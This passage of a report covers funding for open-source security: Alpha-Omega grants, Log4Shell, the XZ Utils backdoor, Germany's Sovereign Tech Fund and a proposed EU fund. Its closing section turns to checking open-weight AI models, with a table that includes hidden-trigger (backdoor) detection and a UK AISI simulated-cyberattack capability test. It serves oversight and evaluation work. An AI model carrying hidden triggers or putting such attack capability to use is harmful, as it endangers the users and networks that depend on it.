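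One of the tools they support is Sigstore, a free service for signing software. When a developer signs a new release, anyone who downloads it can check that it came from that developer and that nobody altered it on the way. Building such a tool costs roughly the same whether ten projects use it or ten thousand, so it suits a fund with many small contributors, but busy maintainers have to adopt it themselves. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources* reports that OpenSSF's courses had nearly 20,000 enrolments in 2025 and that in November 2026 it announced a guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI. Somebody still has to read the code, and a serious flaw in 2021 showed that a lot of code had nobody paid to read it.

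### Log4Shell and the $150 million plan

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to log what they do. In December 2021 its maintainers, a small group of volunteers, disclosed a vulnerability that became known as Log4Shell. Log4j searched the text it was logging for certain expressions and acted on them. One kind of expression made it fetch an object from another server and load it. An attacker could type such an expression into a field that the program logged, such as a username, and Log4j would then run the attacker's code.

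The Log4j vulnerability resembled Heartbleed. It was in a feature that an outside contributor had proposed in 2013 and few users needed, and it stayed in the code for eight years. But the feature worked as its developers had designed it, so a fuzzer that looks for crashes would probably have missed the flaw. A paid reviewer might have caught it by asking why a logging library should load code from untrusted sources.

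Money for the maintainers could not have solved the second half of the problem, which was getting users to install the fixes. The maintainers published a first fix within days and several more as people found gaps in it. Almost two years later, about a quarter of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, according to the security company Sonatype. Many organisations didn't know which of their programs contained the library.

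The White House summoned technology companies to a meeting in January 2022. In May, the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF presented the Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan and asked for about $150 million over two years to fund ten kinds of work. Under the largest item, outside specialists would review up to 200 of the most important open-source components once a year and help fix the problems they found, which is close to what routine scrutiny would require. The two organizations budgeted $42 million for this work in the second year, or $210,000 per component if all 200 were reviewed.

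Six companies (Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware) pledged a little over $30 million at the launch, about a fifth of the total. It is hard to tell how much of this they paid, or whether some of them counted work they were already doing. Traceable spending is much smaller than the plan called for. Alpha-Omega had granted just over $20 million by March 2026, four years after it started (Linux Foundation, 2026). It spent $626,500 on audits and repairs in 2024, or 1.5% of the plan's budget for a full year of reviews.

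### How Alpha-Omega chooses

Google and Microsoft started Alpha-Omega in February 2022 with $5 million, according to its *Reports* page, and Amazon joined later. The "Alpha" part works closely with the maintainers of the most important projects, and "Omega" was meant to apply automated checks to at least 10,000 others.

Alpha-Omega made 10 grants worth over $2.8 million in 2023 and 20 grants worth $4.55 million in 2024. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) puts the total since the fund began at nearly $8.6 million. Adding the $5.8 million for 2025 gives about $14.4 million, well below the $20 million claimed in March 2026. The $20 million may include new grants from early 2026 or money promised for later. In 2024, the fund also began counting each grant in the year the recipient spends it.

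Four people decide who gets Alpha-Omega's money. In 2024 they were employees of Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS), plus Michael Winser, a consultant who had co-founded the fund while at Google. All their significant decisions had been unanimous. Among critical projects, they pick those where an improvement would reach many users and where work could start quickly. They don't try to rank projects by importance, as the Core Infrastructure Initiative did with its census. In their report, they write that the web software Node.js and the programming language Python are both critical, and that the fund should consider both rather than decide which matters more.

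In practice, this favours foundations that can already hire and manage people. Security staff accounted for 63% of the grants in 2024. The Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language, had relied on three part-time volunteers who could only react to problems, and the grant paid for two full-time engineers. At the Python Software Foundation, a full-time "security developer in residence" examined and strengthened Python's whole release process. Alpha-Omega concluded that making security one suitable person's job brings the largest and longest-lasting return.

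The Omega side did less well. In 2024 a contractor, OpenRefactory, scanned more than 9,000 packages and reported 75 bugs, 30 of them severe. Maintainers of small projects made clear that they did not want more work, and Alpha-Omega acknowledged in its annual report that "Adding money isn't a quick fix." It then tried a narrower approach with Apache Airflow, which schedules data-processing jobs and depends on 719 other projects. Airflow's developers picked 16 of these projects and contacted their maintainers personally, which got a better response.

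The report also cited the small number of bugs as a sign that open-source projects are "remarkably secure". This looks like the same mistake as treating OpenSSL's low vulnerability counts after 2016 as proof of clean code. The scan looked for the most common kinds of flaw with 2024 tools, and better tools found many more flaws two years later.

### XZ Utils: money can't vouch for people

A very different attack, on XZ Utils, came to light in March 2024. XZ Utils is a set of file-compression programs that comes with almost every version of Linux, and Lasse Collin maintained it alone. From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful changes. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that Collin was too slow. In June 2022 he replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. He gradually let Tan take over the releases.

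In February 2024, Tan published a version of XZ with a backdoor, hidden code that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second too long and traced the delay to XZ. Most Linux distributions had not yet put the new version into their stable releases.

With a paid second maintainer, Collin might not have had to depend on a stranger. But Tan had done two years of competent work, so a fund looking for someone to support XZ could easily have picked him. Funders can ask who a recipient is and who vouches for them, but a patient attacker can prepare for those questions.

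Alpha-Omega's selection rules would also have made it unlikely to support XZ, because the project had no foundation behind it and nobody free to manage a grant. Alpha-Omega's 2024 report cites the attack (which it dates to March 2023, a year too early) as a reason to protect the online repositories that programmers download packages from. Better protection there would have helped only partly, since Tan was entitled to publish releases. Comparing each release with the public source code would have been a useful check, because part of the backdoor was only in the release file.

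### From finding flaws to sorting them

As AI tools made flaws easier to find, maintainers' capacity to handle the reports became the bottleneck. Many early reports were worthless, which led Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, to stop paying rewards for vulnerability reports in January 2026. OpenSSF's chief security architect, Christopher Robinson, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* that the reports improved from about spring 2026. Better reports take longer to handle because maintainers can no longer dismiss most of them at a glance.

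In January, for example, OpenSSL's developers published twelve vulnerabilities found by one company's AI system. In August, they told Infosecurity Magazine that their security inbox had grown from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. That figure includes enquiries and unconfirmed reports, so it measures workload rather than the number of new flaws. If each message took four hours to assess (an invented figure), nine would take 36 hours, which one person could handle in a week. Seventy would take 280 hours, almost a month's work for two full-time people, before anyone started writing a fix.

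Sorting reports takes this long because someone has to reproduce each problem, check whether another researcher has already reported it and judge whether it matters in real use. Linus Torvalds complained in May that the Linux kernel's private security list had become almost unmanageable, because different people were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. The maintainers of Lodash, a popular JavaScript library, close around 95% of reports, many of which come with a working demonstration, according to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* (a GHSA is a security advisory on the code-hosting site GitHub). Such a demonstration shows that the code behaves in a certain way, but it may assume that the attacker already controls the machine.

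The code change in a security fix is usually small, but the engineer Ulises Gascón writes that newcomers get stuck on the rest of the process. For instance, GitHub's private workspace for preparing a fix does not run a project's automated tests, so maintainers have to check by hand whether the fix breaks anything. According to a count he cites, CVE, the main public register of vulnerabilities, added 88,601 entries in 2026 by 29 October, 125% more than by the same date in 2025.

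The Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million for this problem on 17 March 2026, more than twice what Alpha-Omega gave out in all of 2025. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money. The Foundation named Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI as the donors, which amount to five separate companies because Microsoft owns GitHub and Google DeepMind is part of Google. AWS gave $2.5 million, a fifth of the total, so the five probably paid equal shares, as the founders of the Core Infrastructure Initiative did.

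In *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*, Google security executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2026) said the aim was to move beyond finding flaws to getting fixes into use. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, was more cautious, saying in the announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing and that maintainers needed active help processing the reports.

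Several of the donors sell the AI models that produce these reports, so the grant seems to pay partly for work that their own products create. Much of that work is useful, though, because many of the reports are correct and attackers could find the same flaws with similar tools. The donors find it easier to give computing time than labour. Anthropic separately committed up to $100 million in usage credits for its Mythos Preview model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Credits can help a project check reports and draft fixes, but they don't pay the person who has to approve the result.

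### One grant at the PHP Foundation

Up to 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. The non-profit PHP Foundation, which pays some of the language's developers, received one of the first grants from the March money and used it to start a security team.

Alpha-Omega's *How to Apply* page sets out the current procedure, which takes one quarter of the year:

1. In the first month, a project sends in a short form. It must use a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the most widely accepted definition of open source.
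2. In the second, someone from Alpha-Omega helps suitable applicants write a proposal, including why the software is critical and how they will measure success.
3. In the third, Alpha-Omega decides and pays.

The agreements contain few deadlines because Alpha-Omega thinks rigid milestones can hold back good work. Recipients publish monthly reports instead, and further funding depends on progress. These terms suit routine scrutiny better than the old initiative's milestones did.

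The PHP Foundation's grant came in May 2026, between two of the decision dates in this calendar, so the foundation may have applied under the older rolling application system. The grant paid for a full-time engineer in residence for six months. The foundation wanted someone whom both maintainers and security researchers would trust. Its board consulted community leaders and security experts, then unanimously chose Volker Dusch, who had managed PHP releases and helped maintain a popular PHP testing tool. Dusch also had to plan how the team would continue after the grant ended.

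According to Dusch's first progress report, the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026), he and his volunteers had scanned more than 300 of the most downloaded PHP packages, spoken to 35 maintainers and passed on hundreds of possible vulnerabilities by 23 June. Nearly 100 public fixes followed. He counted one fix only once, although about 200 code repositories applied it. The maintainers who had approached him offered to judge the findings themselves, so he could concentrate on writing small programs that reproduced each problem.

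He had done little for PHP itself because he had run out of time and AI scanners gave much poorer results on the language's complex core than on ordinary packages. He planned to spend more time on it in the following months. A second engineer, Daniel Scherzer, joined the team in September (Barron, 2026, *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*).

In October 2026, outside researchers working with AI found two critical flaws in PHP itself. Both were about ten years old and let attackers run their own code on a web server. The PHP project released the fixes on 21 October, a day early because details had leaked. The Indian Express' *Who keeps the internet running* reports that Japan's Finance Ministry and the Port of Rotterdam were among those that took services offline as a precaution. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency had paid for a 2025 audit of PHP's core that did not find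 the flaws, though it may not have covered the affected code.

The PHP Foundation's director, Elizabeth Barron, said in Reuters' *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says* that she was its only full-time employee, alongside 14 mostly part-time contractors. PHP was also receiving almost twice as many proposed code changes as a year earlier, with no comparable growth in contributors. Ondřej Surý, a volunteer who prepares PHP for installation on Linux servers, received about a year's worth of donations in 24 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Ondřej Surý*. OpenSSL had seen a similar surge in donations after Heartbleed.

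The grant was meant to help the thousands of packages around PHP, and a hundred fixes in the first weeks is a good return on one salary. But one engineer on a six-month contract has to leave most of the work undone, and the core of the language, which all those packages depend on, was the hardest part to check and got the least attention in the first month.

Dusch's post is part of a larger programme. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* page lists 26 "security engineers in residence" in 11 software communities. Alpha-Omega projects that they will check, sort or fix about 7,300 findings in six months, or about 11 per engineer per week. It extrapolated this from surveys that each covered two weeks, and nobody has audited it. A firmer figure comes from Drupal, a website-building system, whose security team published 256 advisories between June and October 2026, more than in the previous 30 months combined.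 Alpha-Omega has already renewed the programme for another six months.

Alpha-Omega wants recipients to eventually pay for this work themselves. Alpha-Omega (2024) reported that the Rust and Eclipse foundations had added security to their annual budgets, but a year later it said the path to self-funded security staff was long. Its target for 2025 was for a third of the organisations it supported to find at least one other source of security funding, which implies that most would still depend on Alpha-Omega.

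### Asking companies for engineers

If skilled people are the main shortage, a fund can ask companies for people as well as money. The Linux Foundation and OpenSSF did this in June 2026 with Akrites, a coalition of more than 20 founding members. Each member must pay a fee and supply one to ten engineers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. The engineers are to sort incoming reports, merge duplicates and send usable fixes to the original projects. Robinson, who is also Akrites' technical chief, had received thousands of reports within two months and estimated that 30% were duplicates.

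Akrites also addresses some of what went wrong with Log4j and XZ. According to ITmedia's *「AIによる攻撃からOSSを守れ」ビッグテックや金融、通信企業が取り組むAkritesプロジェクトとは*, the project intends to take over critical packages that their maintainers have abandoned, and to judge its success by whether operators have installed a fix. A fund led by Alpha-Omega provided the seed money. It is too early to tell whether companies will send their best engineers or whoever is available.

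Athena, a commercial coalition, reduces free-riding by giving its members early access to security fixes. Members pool the vulnerabilities they find, and the security company Chainguard prepares repaired versions that members can use before the flaws become public. The original projects get the information later. Early access gives companies a strong reason to join, but small users remain exposed after members are protected.

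### Do the donors mostly help themselves?

Three of the four people who ran Alpha-Omega in 2024 worked for the three companies that funded it. That year's grants went to projects including the Linux kernel, Python, Node.js and Rust, which all three companies rely on heavily. Critics can reasonably object that the companies are outsourcing their own maintenance and presenting it as charity.

The usual reply is that most other people use the same software as these companies, which is largely true of the projects above. AWS, Google and Microsoft run servers for millions of customers, so a flaw in Linux affects nearly everyone at once. The 2026 engineers also work on Perl and Erlang, two older programming languages that are far from central to the donors' business. Self-interest can also persuade companies to give when appeals to duty don't. In the 2024 report, a manager at the American bank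 Citi praised the Airflow work for helping users "including Citi", and by March 2026 Citi was backing Alpha-Omega.

The donors' own servers ran on Linux systems that included XZ Utils, so they had a selfish reason to support it, yet its only maintainer was working unpaid. The donors more likely neglected it out of ignorance than selfishness. Alpha-Omega's grants show a clearer bias towards organisations that are ready to hire someone, and a more independent board would have the same bias if it used the same rules. Reaching projects like XZ Utils would take people who search for neglected projects, as the old initiative tried to do with its census.

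Donor control matters more when the donors compete with what they are paying to check. Alpha-Omega has funded audits of AI software, including vLLM, a program that many companies use to run open-weight models. The donors can all benefit from a safer vLLM, but an open-weight model may compete with the models that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell, so those companies would have much less reason to pay to make it more reliable.

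## How does Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund work, and does it help?

The Sovereign Tech Fund spends German federal money on maintenance and security work for open-source software that other software depends on. Under this model of public commissioning, a state body contracts for a specified piece of work, and anyone may use the result. Taxes pay for it, so a company can't avoid contributing by waiting for others to go first. A government is also less likely than a technology company to sell something that competes with the software it pays to check. The few funded projects that anyone has studied closely became much more active, but nobody has yet shown that their software became more secure.

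The German economics ministry set up the fund in 2022 at SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation. In November 2024 the fund became the main programme of a new organisation, the Sovereign Tech Agency. The agency also runs a resilience programme, which commissions security audits and rewards people who report vulnerabilities, and a fellowship that pays maintainers directly. In 2026 it added a scheme to help ten maintainers take part in writing technical standards, according to Biometric Update's *Germany launches program to bring open source maintainers into standards bodies*.

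### From application to contract

The software can come from anywhere in the world, but it must have an open licence and the proposed work must cost more than €50,000, according to the Sovereign Tech Agency's *Sovereign Tech Fund* page. There is no upper limit, and contracts run for 6 to 24 months. The agency judges applications by six criteria:

- **Prevalence:** how much other software uses the technology.
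- **Relevance:** whether important sectors such as health care, energy or education rely on it.
- **Vulnerability:** whether important work lacks money or can't get done for other structural reasons. (Here the word refers to neglect, not to a flaw in the code.)
- **Public interest:** what society would gain from the investment.
- **Activities:** whether the planned work is well defined and realistic for its budget and schedule.
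- **Expertise:** whether the applicants belong to the project's recognised community or have its endorsement.

The agency does not pay for prototypes or for work that another public body already funds. It also says it isn't looking for applications that people use directly, such as messaging apps. It seems to apply this rule loosely, since KDE, which makes a desktop environment for Linux, is to receive €1,285,200 over 2026 and 2027, according to Tux Machines' *KDE Receives Over €1M from Sovereign Tech Fund for Software Development* (2026).

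These criteria would have suited XZ Utils better than Alpha-Omega's because they favour neglected projects. But Lasse Collin would have had to plan more than €50,000 of work while already struggling to maintain the project as an unpaid hobby. The test of expertise would probably not have stopped the attacker, Jia Tan, whom Collin trusted.

The agency allows up to ten weeks to check an application against the rules and criteria. A programme manager then works out the details with the applicant and consults outside experts, which takes up to eight weeks. Legal checks and the contract take up to eight more. The whole process can therefore take six months, which is reasonable for planned work but too slow for an emergency. A project that was overwhelmed by AI-generated vulnerability reports in spring 2026 and applied at once might not have got its contract until the autumn.

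The process took even longer in 2025 because the German parliament had not passed a budget before that year's election. The government was operating under provisional rules, and the agency warned applicants to expect delays of several months. Public money solves the free-rider problem among companies, but elections and late budgets can delay maintainers' funding.

### How much money, and for how many projects?

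Published totals for the fund differ, mostly because they come from different dates. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund had about €1.3 million in its pilot phase and supported nine projects. By late 2024, when it became an agency, it had made €23.5 million available, according to heise online's *More than funding*. Biometric Update put the total at €37.3 million in about May 2026, and *Building a Method* (Domenech Burin, 2026) puts it at €39 million by November, for more than 110 projects. Tux Machines was still repeating an older total of €24.6 million for more than 60 projects in May 2026.

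Publication dates don't explain all the differences between the project counts. Laia Domenech Burin, a data scientist at the agency, reported 187 projects in a paper published a few months before the one with the figure of more than 110. The larger figure may count individual pieces of software, and the smaller one the organisations or communities with contracts.

The budget is hard to compare with these totals. For 2025, a parliamentary committee approved almost €29 million for the whole programme, about €4 million more than the cabinet had requested, according to heise online's *Budget 2025*. About €18.4 million of this was meant for the fund itself. The published totals rose by only €13.8 million between late 2024 and May 2026, or roughly €9 million a year, which is about half of what the committee had planned. The missing budget probably explains some of the gap. Some of it may also be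 bookkeeping, since money "made available" is not necessarily the same as money "invested".

Even at the slower rate, Germany probably spent more than Alpha-Omega, which gave $5.8 million in grants in 2025. But by late 2024 the German fund had received 500 applications for a total of €114 million, almost five times what it had made available.

### What Germany buys and what industry buys

*An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (Ruohonen, Choudhary and Alami, 2024) compares the two kinds of funder using every grant that the German agency and OpenSSF listed on their websites on 27 November 2024. There were 44 German grants and 24 from OpenSSF. Judging by the donors and recipients mentioned in the paper, the OpenSSF grants were largely or entirely Alpha-Omega's.

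They read each description and assigned up to three themes for the kind of security work and up to three for the reasons behind the grant. The largest differences, and the themes the two funders share, were as follows:

| Theme | German agency (44 grants) | OpenSSF (24 grants) |
|---|---|---|
| *Kind of security work* | | |
| Supply chain | 16 | 17 |
| Audits | 3 | 11 |
| Cryptography | 9 | 0 |
| Network security | 8 | 0 |
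| *Reason for the grant* | | |
| Cyber security | 19 | 23 |
| Sustainability | 18 | 1 |
| New features | 14 | 3 |
| Testing and bug fixing | 13 | 11 |
| Better engineering processes | 1 | 13 |

Supply chain here means the tools and online repositories programmers use to get other people's code. Both funders care about these but differ on most other things. Audits appear in almost half of OpenSSF's grants and in 7% of the German ones. Sustainability, meaning a project's ability to keep going, appears as a reason for 41% of the German grants and only one of OpenSSF's. OpenSSF mostly pays to make software safer, while the German fund also pays to keep it going, for instance by replacing components at the end of their useful life.

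The gap in audits may be smaller than the 44 listed grants suggest. The fund's rules treat development as the main purpose and allow an audit only where the project needs one, but the agency commissions other audits through its resilience programme, and the list may not include those.

The counts are also based on little information, because most descriptions were only a few paragraphs long. The lead author classified them first and made the final decision when colleagues disagreed. This is adequate for a difference as large as 18 to 1, but I would not rely on the smaller differences.

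Ruohonen and colleagues also made two numerical slips. They put the average grant at "a little below four thousand euros", which can't be right because the German minimum is €50,000. They almost certainly meant a little below four hundred thousand, because they say an average grant would pay six engineers €5,000 a month for a year, which comes to €360,000. The older German total fits this too, since €24.6 million divided among 60 projects is €410,000 each. The second slip is in the totals under their list of reasons, which repeat those of another table and don't match the numbers above them. The individual counts seem unaffected.

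They also ask how the funders decide what is critical, pointing to €450,000 that the German agency granted to improve a JavaScript library's documentation. They suggest that the two funders should coordinate, since both gave money to FreeBSD and the Python Software Foundation. The German rules exclude double funding only where the other funder is a public body.

### Two months inside PHP

The agency paid for an audit of PHP before the release of PHP 8.4. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund arranged the work, and the French security company Quarkslab carried it out over two months in 2024.

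The PHP Foundation and the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund drew up the list of priorities. It covered the program that keeps PHP running on web servers, the code that handles uploaded files, the connection to MySQL databases, and PHP's functions for passwords, encryption and random numbers. Quarkslab described how an attacker might approach each part, and the PHP developers approved the description. Quarkslab's staff then read the code, using fuzzers to speed up the search and test their suspicions. The brief also included writing new fuzzers that could run on Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which would keep checking the code after the audit.

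The auditors, Bossuat, Loayza Meneses and colleagues (2025), reported 27 findings, of which 17 affected security and ten were informational. They rated two of the 17 as high severity, six as medium and nine as low, and their itemised list matches those numbers. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* instead lists three as high, five as medium and nine as low. A heise online report, headlined *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*, counted all 27 findings as vulnerabilities, but the ten informational ones included matters such as missing documentation.

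One of the two serious flaws closely resembled Heartbleed. A malicious database server could make PHP read past the end of a buffer and reveal part of its memory, including data from other requests. Eleven of the 27 findings concerned the functions through which PHP programs use OpenSSL. For example, PHP padded encryption keys that were too short and truncated those that were too long. Such mistakes would weaken the encryption even if OpenSSL's own code had no flaws.

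Fixing the issues took longer than finding them. When Bossuat and colleagues published their account in 2025, they withheld the details of two findings because the developers were still working on complicated fixes. The PHP Foundation, in its announcement, and OSTIF, the fund that arranged the audit, both say all the issues have been addressed.

The PHP Foundation also warned that the budget had not covered the entire codebase, and it invited companies to sponsor a fuller audit. These gaps may be why the audit missed the two old, critical flaws that came to light in October 2026. The two-month audit found 17 security problems in the most exposed parts of a very widely used language, but routine audits would have required a new contract for each version.

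### Did funded projects do more work?

Most of the fund's contracts pay for development. The effect of that money is harder to judge than the effect of paying for an audit, which at least produces a list of findings, because the project might have done the same development work anyway. In *Measuring the Invisible*, Domenech Burin (2026) tried to estimate what would have happened without the money. Her study has a comparison group, unlike Walden's study of OpenSSL.

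She studied four projects from the pilot round: the Python Package Index, where Python programmers download code; RubyGems, its equivalent for Ruby; the scientific programming language Fortran; and curl. Together they had 12 code repositories. From a list of a million important open-source projects, she selected 62 unfunded repositories that resembled the funded ones in popularity and in how much other software depended on them.

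No single repository is a good stand-in for curl. Domenech Burin therefore used a method called generalised synthetic control, which builds a prediction from many repositories at once. It assumes that a few hidden trends drive activity everywhere, such as the spread of AI coding tools, and that each repository follows them to a different degree. The estimate takes three steps:

1. Use the unfunded repositories to estimate the hidden trends.
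2. Look at each funded repository before its contract and measure how closely it followed each trend.
3. Extend this pattern past the date of the contract to predict activity without funding, then subtract the prediction from what happened.

In symbols:

yᵢₜ = λᵢ₁f₁ₜ + … + λᵢᵣfᵣₜ + δᵢₜDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the logarithm of activity in repository i during quarter t. The f terms are the r hidden trends, and the λ terms are the repository's sensitivity to each. Dᵢₜ is 1 once the repository has its contract and 0 otherwise, δᵢₜ is the effect of the funding, and εᵢₜ is noise. She used three to seven trends, depending on the kind of activity.

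Because y is a logarithm, an average effect of δ corresponds to a change of (e^δ − 1) × 100%. For commits, δ was 0.8912, which corresponds to 143.8% more commits than predicted. If a hypothetical repository had 100 commits a quarter before its contract and the trends implied a fall to 80, an effect of this size would mean about 195 commits, 143.8% more than 80.

Domenech Burin converts only the four statistically significant results into percentages. The same formula gives the other three:

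| Measure | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| New issues (bug reports and requests) | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Merged pull requests (accepted code changes) | +175.5% | 0.040 |
| Commits | +143.8% | 0.006 |
| New pull requests (proposed code changes) | +137.8% | 0.038 |
| Closed issues | +127% | 0.156 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.935 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.059 |

The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the funding had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Missing that threshold doesn't mean the effect was zero. The estimate for closed issues is nearly as large as the one for commits, but the repositories varied too much to rule out chance. The estimate for releases is a fall of almost half, and it narrowly misses the threshold. Developers may have been combining their work into fewer, larger releases,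 but the model also predicted releases poorly before the funding began, so this estimate is weak evidence.

Activity more than doubled with no sign of more contributors, which suggests that the money bought more time from existing developers. Domenech Burin draws the same conclusion and adds that money alone may not relieve the shortage of maintainers.

The increases are unsurprising because the projects were under contract to write code, but their sizes are much less certain. Domenech Burin treats them as signs of direction rather than precise estimates because the confidence intervals are wide. Five of the 12 repositories belong to the Python Package Index and only one to curl, and repositories in the same project share people and plans, so the sample is effectively smaller than 12. She also tested seven measures, which raises the odds of a chance finding. Under a strict correction that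 divides the significance threshold by seven, only the results for new issues and commits remain significant.

Selection also makes the fund's effect hard to measure. Projects apply when they have a plan and someone ready to carry it out, so some might have become more active even without a contract. Domenech Burin points out that the best comparison would be with applicants that nearly got funding, but they had not agreed to the use of their data for research.

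Her description of the data also contains an error. She reports 54 quarters of activity before funding for each repository, beginning in 2015. Fewer than 50 quarters passed between then and the paper's publication in mid-2026, and even fewer before projects in the pilot round signed their contracts. This may be only a mistake in the text, and she has published her materials so that others can check.

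Her employer has an obvious interest in a good result, but she also reported disappointing findings, such as the growing number of new issues. She would probably have left those out if she were trying to flatter the agency. The more serious limitation is that none of the seven measures is about security, so a project could double its commits while adding as many vulnerabilities as it removed.

### Choosing better measures

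In a November 2026 follow-up, Domenech Burin describes how the agency is trying to choose measures that match each contract. She makes no new claim about what the funding caused. Curl's contract included work on 122 known bugs, so she proposes measuring how many issues its developers closed and how quickly. For the Python Package Index, she would track security practices as well as code changes.

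Even well-chosen numbers can be misleading. More published vulnerabilities may mean people are looking harder, as happened at OpenSSL, and fewer commits may mean the software needs less upkeep. She therefore combines the numbers with interviews, though maintainers who hope for another contract may not feel free to criticise the agency that awards it.

The agency's team has built a tool that searches a project's history for when signs of good security practice appeared or disappeared. This measures security more directly than counting commits does, but like the best-practices badge, it records habits rather than flaws. The team also depends on ecosyste.ms, an open dataset about open-source software that relies on a single, poorly funded maintainer, so its own research is exposed to the problem it studies.

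She wants the agency to start collecting measurements when a project applies. If applicants agreed to this upfront, the agency could use those it didn't fund as the comparison group that her first study lacked.

### A fund for the whole European Union

Germany's taxpayers fund this work, which anyone in the world can use for free. Governments therefore face the same free-rider problem that companies faced over OpenSSL, because each can leave Germany to pay. A European fund would spread the cost over 27 countries, although users elsewhere would still pay nothing.

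OpenForum Europe, a Belgian non-profit that promotes open source, has led the campaign for such a fund. Its July 2025 feasibility study, *Funding Europe's Open Digital Infrastructure*, argues that steady investment in shared software would improve security and make Europe less dependent on others. In a public letter, OpenForum Europe (2026) asks for at least €350 million over seven years, or €50 million a year, which is more than five times the recent pace of the German fund. An earlier proposal, *Securing the EU's Digital Sovereignty and Competitiveness* (2025), asked for €54 million.

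The proposed fund would add about 0.02% to Europe's annual spending on IT products and services. The European Commission puts that spending at €264 billion, most of it on proprietary products, according to *How the EU’s Tech Sovereignty Package Finally Puts Open Source* (Gates, Givropoulou and Karhu, 2026). But a low price is not evidence that the fund would work, and the feasibility study had backers with a stake in the outcome. Gates, Nummelin Carlberg and colleagues acknowledge that Microsoft's GitHub helped pay for the study and that the German agency contributed advice.

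So far the EU Sovereign Tech Fund exists only as a pilot. Open Future's *Digital Commons EDIC announces leadership and initial projects* (2026) reports that the pilot was among the first projects of a consortium for shared digital infrastructure, which France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded in October 2025. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency runs the pilot and shares the cost with the EU. In November 2026 the agency was still asking developers which software mattered most and what that software needed. Its *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey* states that answering was not a way to apply for money. A fund as large as OpenForum Europe wants would probably have to wait for the next EU budget, which runs from 2028 to 2034.

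(The Commission's proposed Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, worth €50 billion, is something else. It would buy stakes in European companies, according to TelecomTV's *EC preps €50bn sovereign tech equity fund*.)

One objection is that taxpayers would be subsidising Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which use the same software and can easily afford to maintain it. These companies would also have less reason to contribute if they expected governments to step in. The objection is fair but hard to act on, because nobody can fix a flaw in PHP for small users only, and leaving it unfixed to avoid helping Google would hurt small users more than Google.

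Others may doubt that the fund would do much for European independence. In *The EU Open Source Strategy*, the European Commission aims to promote European open alternatives to foreign proprietary products, whereas the pilot accepts suggestions for software from anywhere. A safer Python would not free a ministry from an American cloud provider, but it would reduce the risk of a failure that affects every provider at once. That is a good reason to have the fund, though a different one from sovereignty.

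The hardest objection to answer is that a larger budget may not bring in more developers. Domenech Burin found no growth in the number of contributors, and maintainers were already short of time before AI tools multiplied the reports they receive. If €9 million a year mostly buys extra hours from existing developers, they may not have enough spare hours for €50 million to buy. Longer contracts might help, since a project is more likely to train a newcomer if it can pay that person for several years. The German fund currently limits contracts to two years.

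## Who pays to check open-weight models today?

Developers, government institutes, research funders and companies that use open-weight models each pay for some checks of them. The most detailed published results come from the American and British governments, which mainly measure how capable a few leading models are. It is much less clear who pays to check ordinary models for behavioural flaws, or to recheck a model after it changes. Germany's economics ministry, which had earlier set up the Sovereign Tech Fund, gave about €20 million to build an open model called Soofi, but the published figures don't show whether any of it paid for independent testing.

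### What a full check would include

Developers have no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a model is safe enough to publish, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel found in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). Any list of checks is therefore partly a matter of judgement, but routine scrutiny of one release would probably need at least these five:

| Check | Staff | Computing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
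| Dangerous capabilities | Specialists who can build realistic tasks, such as security engineers | Low for each attempt | The model itself, without outside filters |
| Refusals and reliability | People who can judge answers in the right subject and language | Low | The model itself |
| Hidden triggers | Researchers who study the inside of models | Hard to predict | The weights, and ideally the training data |
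| Popular modified versions | Engineers to automate the tests, and someone to choose the versions | The cost of the other checks, once per version | The weights of every version |
| Repeats after updates | Permanent staff | The same again each time | Early copies, if the results are to come before release |

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network. Running one can be inexpensive. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a long simulated cyberattack in which each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Using all 100 million cost an estimated $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

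AISI made ten attempts with each model, which comes to about $460 for GLM-5.2. It also gave each model five attempts at each of 70 shorter tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. That is at most 875 million tokens, or about $400 at the same price per token, which would bring the total for GLM-5.2 to under $900. AISI rented the models from other providers, so it may have paid more, but even ten times as much would be small compared with a security engineer's salary.

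Building the tests takes much more work. The simulated network in the long test has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of the attack. Specialists have to design such tests and eventually replace them, because models get good enough to pass them or the questions end up in training data.

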